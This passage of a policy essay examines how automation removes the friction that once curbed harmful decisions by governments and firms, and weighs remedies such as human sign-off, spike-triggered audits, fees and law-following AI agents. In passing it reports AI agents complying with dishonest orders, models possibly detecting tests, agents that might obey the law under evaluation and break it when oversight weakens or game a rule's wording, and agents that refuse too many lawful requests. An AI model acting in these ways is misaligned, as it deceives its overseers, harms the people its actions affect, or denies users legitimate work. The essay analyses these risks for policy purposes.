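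Organisations also have lawyers, auditors and written procedures, which could stop a dishonest instruction before it reached a person or an agent. But large organisations can spread responsibility so widely that, like a participant turning the dial, no one feels they have given a dishonest order. None of these experiments included such a structure. The simulated companies were a few paragraphs of text, and some models may have detected that they were being tested.

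The experiments also measure whether an agent carries out an instruction, not whether an organisation gives more harmful instructions because it expects obedience. Köbis and colleagues' participants wrote their instructions before any person or machine responded, so they never learned that people refuse more often than machines. A direct test would let managers give repeated orders to either people or agents, and see whether each order is refused before choosing the next. If refusals affect managers' decisions, those with human staff would gradually stop giving dishonest orders, while those with compliant agents would continue.

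## Rules that make harmful actions costly again

Lawmakers who think that making actions easier to carry out causes harm can deliberately make them harder. Most of their rules rely on human sign-off, meaning a person must approve a machine-prepared decision before it takes effect. This is meant to restore the staff time that each case used to take and the chance that somebody will refuse.

### What the sign-off laws require

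*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that staff can overrule the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The best-known of these policies is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

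An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click a button, but the UK's data regulator has said that Article 22 still covers decisions that people merely rubber-stamp. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand and overrule them. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

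Several US states now require a person to sign off when a health insurer refuses care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. However, federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws do not cover the nursing home denials that the Senate subcommittee investigated. The subcommittee's 2024 report recommended a federal rule to stop predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. Requiring sign-off alone would change little in Medicare Advantage, since the insurers say that a person already makes every final denial.

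### Ninety-six seconds a case

A reviewer who has to approve 300 cases in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 96 seconds for each, enough to read about 400 words. If she costs her employer $50 an hour, each approval costs $1.33. If a tool had cut the cost of acting from $600 to $50, her review would raise it to only $51.33, and in the threshold model the organisation's decisions would hardly change. A half-hour review would cost $25 per case, and the office would need 19 reviewers to handle the same 300 cases a day.

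The workload also gives her a reason to agree. If looking into a doubtful case takes 20 minutes, she loses the time she needs for 12 others. If she looked into one case in five, that work alone would take two and a half days for each day's cases.

Some reviewers have spent far less than 96 seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and did not deny anyone care.

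### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Spanish police use a scoring system called VioGén to estimate a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. The score determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk, The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported.

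The 95% agreement rate alone does not show that officers were careless, because careful officers would also agree that often with a score that was right 95% of the time. A better test is how often reviewers disagree with the score when it is wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands, and they approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a test, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89% of them, the developer website Hyrax reported. The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because fewer interruptions let customers run the agent for longer. Users did reject 39% of the agent's plans, which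 suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed fraud findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that its computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In most reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

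Investigators therefore seem to have prevented many false accusations, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44% is still very high. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier statement from the agency, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Staff involvement does not prevent such mistakes if staff use the same faulty method as the software.

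Screeners at a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). By contrast, in an online experiment with 292 people, participants who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were least likely to intervene on the least accurate ones (Sele and Chugunova, 2024, *Putting a human in the loop*). Being able to adjust the recommendations made people more willing to use the algorithm but made their decisions less accurate.

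Judges often overrule risk scores, with mixed results. In Kentucky, they ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial gaps in pretrial release. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that following a scoring system in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often did not follow it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges appear to have used facts about the case that the algorithm lacked.

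This may explain why the hotline screeners did well, since they probably knew things about a family that the score left out. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary has nothing to compare it with.

### Making sign-off harder to fake

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues used two experiments, in which people judged defendants, to test whether this order matters. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before making up their minds.

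*Data Governance* also recommends limiting workloads, checking a sample of approvals, and requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. Under the last rule, the reviewer with 300 cases could no longer save time by approving them.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether a review is real. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests looking at rejection rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on each case. It warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, so someone also has to read individual cases. An inspector could also slip in cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

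These measures do little if reviewers cannot safely disagree. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* explains that the researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of workers who take the blame when an automated system fails. Sign-off might then reduce an organisation's expected penalty by giving it an employee to blame.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that isolated workers clicking "approve" have only formal control. He thinks liberal government depends on officials who argue with each other, question their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. If he is right, a sign-off rule makes harmful actions take up a reviewer's time again but does little to make refusal an obstacle again, because refusal came partly from people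 talking to one another.

### Notice and reasons before the action

A duty to warn people in advance gives them time to object before they lose anything. In Michigan, about 1,500 of the 6,872 reversed findings might have been different if the agency had made contact and waited. In 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% the information had arrived after the decision. A state audit in 2016 also found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

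Giving people notice protects those who never reply only if the organisation still needs evidence against them. Robodebt's operators and the Michigan agency both sent people letters or questionnaires, then treated silence as proof. A waiting period limits how many people an organisation can act against only if staff must answer each objection before acting. Otherwise, 10,000 people can wait 30 days at the same time.

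Writing reasons used to take work, but AI now makes it almost effortless, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants. A duty to give reasons therefore no longer slows an organisation down much. It is still useful because a specific reason gives the person affected, or a court, something to check.

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. In its *Government Response* (2023), the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, more powers for the Ombudsman's office, and legal duties for officials who deal with its investigations. The government began consulting on the framework in November 2024. It rejected the commission's closing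 suggestion to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents, such as the misleading paper that had won approval for Robodebt.

### Audits triggered by a sudden rise

Some rules could apply only when an organisation starts acting far more often than before. For example, an agency might have to stop for an outside audit when it reaches twice its previous annual total. Robodebt, which sent as many letters in a week as officers had reviewed files in a year, would then have stopped for an audit after two weeks. A sharp rise in revenue can also trigger such a rule. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review.

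The Senate subcommittee similarly recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare collect Medicare Advantage figures for each type of service and audit insurers whose denial rates rise notably. The agency needs the figures first, because an overall denial rate can hide a sharp rise in denials for one kind of care, as it did at UnitedHealthcare.

There is little direct evidence on how well such triggers work. Claude Code has a small version, in which the agent goes back to asking for permission after three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session. In a larger organisation, managers could avoid a trigger by raising the numbers slowly or splitting them between offices. Innocent causes could also set one off, as when a recession leads to more eviction filings. An audit is therefore a better response than a ban, because it places relatively little burden on an organisation with a good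 explanation.

### Fees and penalties for each action

A fee raises the cost of every action, rightful or not, and it worked to some extent in the eviction courts. A penalty applies only to wrongful actions, but it may be paid years later.

Michigan paid $20 million to settle a class action by about 3,000 people whom it had falsely accused of fraud. They waited nearly nine years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement comes to about $6,700 for each plaintiff, or $500 if divided among all of the roughly 40,000 people accused. In 2017 the agency had also announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. Together, the settlement and refunds are less than the $66 million growth in its penalty fund, though some of those penalties were probably valid.

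Penalties are weakest against governments. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains that officials do not usually pay damages themselves and that legal immunities protect many of them. Private companies are often insured, and a penalty then changes their conduct only if insurers charge careless customers more or require them to improve. Workshop participants noted that insurers do not seem to have achieved this in cybersecurity.

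Penalties could be smaller if decisions were easier to challenge, because more people would challenge them. If 60% of Medicare Advantage patients who were denied nursing home care appealed, instead of 18%, and they won as often, the fine needed to remove the insurer's gain would fall from about $62,000 to about $9,600 for each reversed denial. Paying the fine to the patient would encourage more people to appeal, though the additional appeals would probably be weaker and succeed less often.

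### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

To make refusal an obstacle to harmful actions again, O'Keefe et al. propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They compare this with existing rules for people who hold power. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and the FBI generally does not hire convicted felons. Similarly, an organisation that wanted to use a powerful agent would have to show that the agent was disposed to obey the law.

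They choose law rather than morality as the standard because elected legislatures make it, official sources record it, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. But the law binds persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. The proposal would therefore place legal duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons.

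Critics doubt that developers can make such obedience reliable. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks legal duties for AI agents are feasible, but warns that an agent could obey the law during evaluation and break it when oversight weakens. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI systems could learn to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The experiments with agents under pressure from managers give some support to these doubts.

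The Cambridge workshop reported in Lawfare also considered what would happen if the design worked too well. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and Zurich removed a speed camera after it issued millions in fines. An agent that refused every technical violation could enforce old rules more strictly than any legislature intended. It would also need a way to interpret ambiguous statutes. If it refused too many lawful requests, customers would look for a less strict one. Participants disagreed about whether liability could control private companies' agents, but few disputed that liability would be a weaker check on a government's AI agents than on its human staff.

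A law-following agent also has to know the facts. Robodebt's Cabinet paper stated that no new legislation was necessary, so an agent that trusted the paper might have gone ahead with the scheme. Even an agent that knew the facts would carry out harmful orders that are lawful, such as filing for eviction every month against a tenant who pays late.

### The case against adding friction

Delay and paperwork also block things that people want. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a US government estimate that an environmental impact statement took 1,675 days on average, more than four and a half years. It also cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks that regulation requires. Slow procedures can also help the corrupt. Albania plans to let an AI system choose government suppliers so that officials cannot favour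 their friends, and Livermore accepts that this may be a reasonable use.

Perault and Woods (2024), in *Governing Robophobia*, argue that people, including policymakers, distrust machines too much. They cite a RAND estimate that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75% safer, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives. They also cite an experiment in which most people preferred a human doctor's advice even when told that a robot's would be more accurate. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

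Their examples are real, but people do not always distrust machines. Some stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that in other experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The public may be too wary of a new machine that the employees who use it every day trust too much.

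AI may also make regulation cheaper to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to run safety tests, write compliance reports and monitor for incidents. They suggest that some rules on AI should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and too late. Some costs would remain, such as the cost of redesigning a product.

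Using software to comply with rules helps when the rules produce information, because a report or a test result is just as useful if software prepares it. But it defeats rules that work because complying takes effort. If a law requires a written justification so that officials will think before acting, software that writes 1,000 justifications in an hour removes that protection, even though the officials still comply fully.

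### Costs that fall on the harmful cases

Mowshowitz argues that necessary friction should destroy as little value as possible, and that a tax is often best because somebody else receives the money. An hour in a queue benefits nobody. This is a good reason to prefer a filing fee to a slow court, but a fee does not separate wrongful cases from the rest. In the earlier example with 5,500 weak cases, a $550 fee would stop all of them, though only 1,100 were wrongful.

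Rules about evidence can be more selective. After the US Department of Labor stopped Michigan from relying on averaged quarterly wages, the state agency needed a weekly breakdown from the employer. That rule adds almost no work when the weekly records exist, and it blocks the inference behind most of the false findings that staff had helped to make. But employers were often slow to supply the records, so some people who had cheated will have escaped. A similar rule in Australia would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts, regardless of who approved them.

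Lawmakers can also require more effort for one outcome of a decision than for the other. An insurer can safely let software approve care on its own if only a clinician who has read the file can refuse it. This speeds up decisions that help patients and slows down those that may harm them, although the insurer then loses more money to wrongful approvals.

Neither approach works when the harm comes from decisions that are lawful and accurate. A landlord who files for eviction over rent the tenant does owe has made no mistake for a reviewer to find. A fee that the landlord cannot pass on would reduce filings, but it would also deter some landlords with good reason to file, and legislators have to decide how many justified filings they are willing to prevent.
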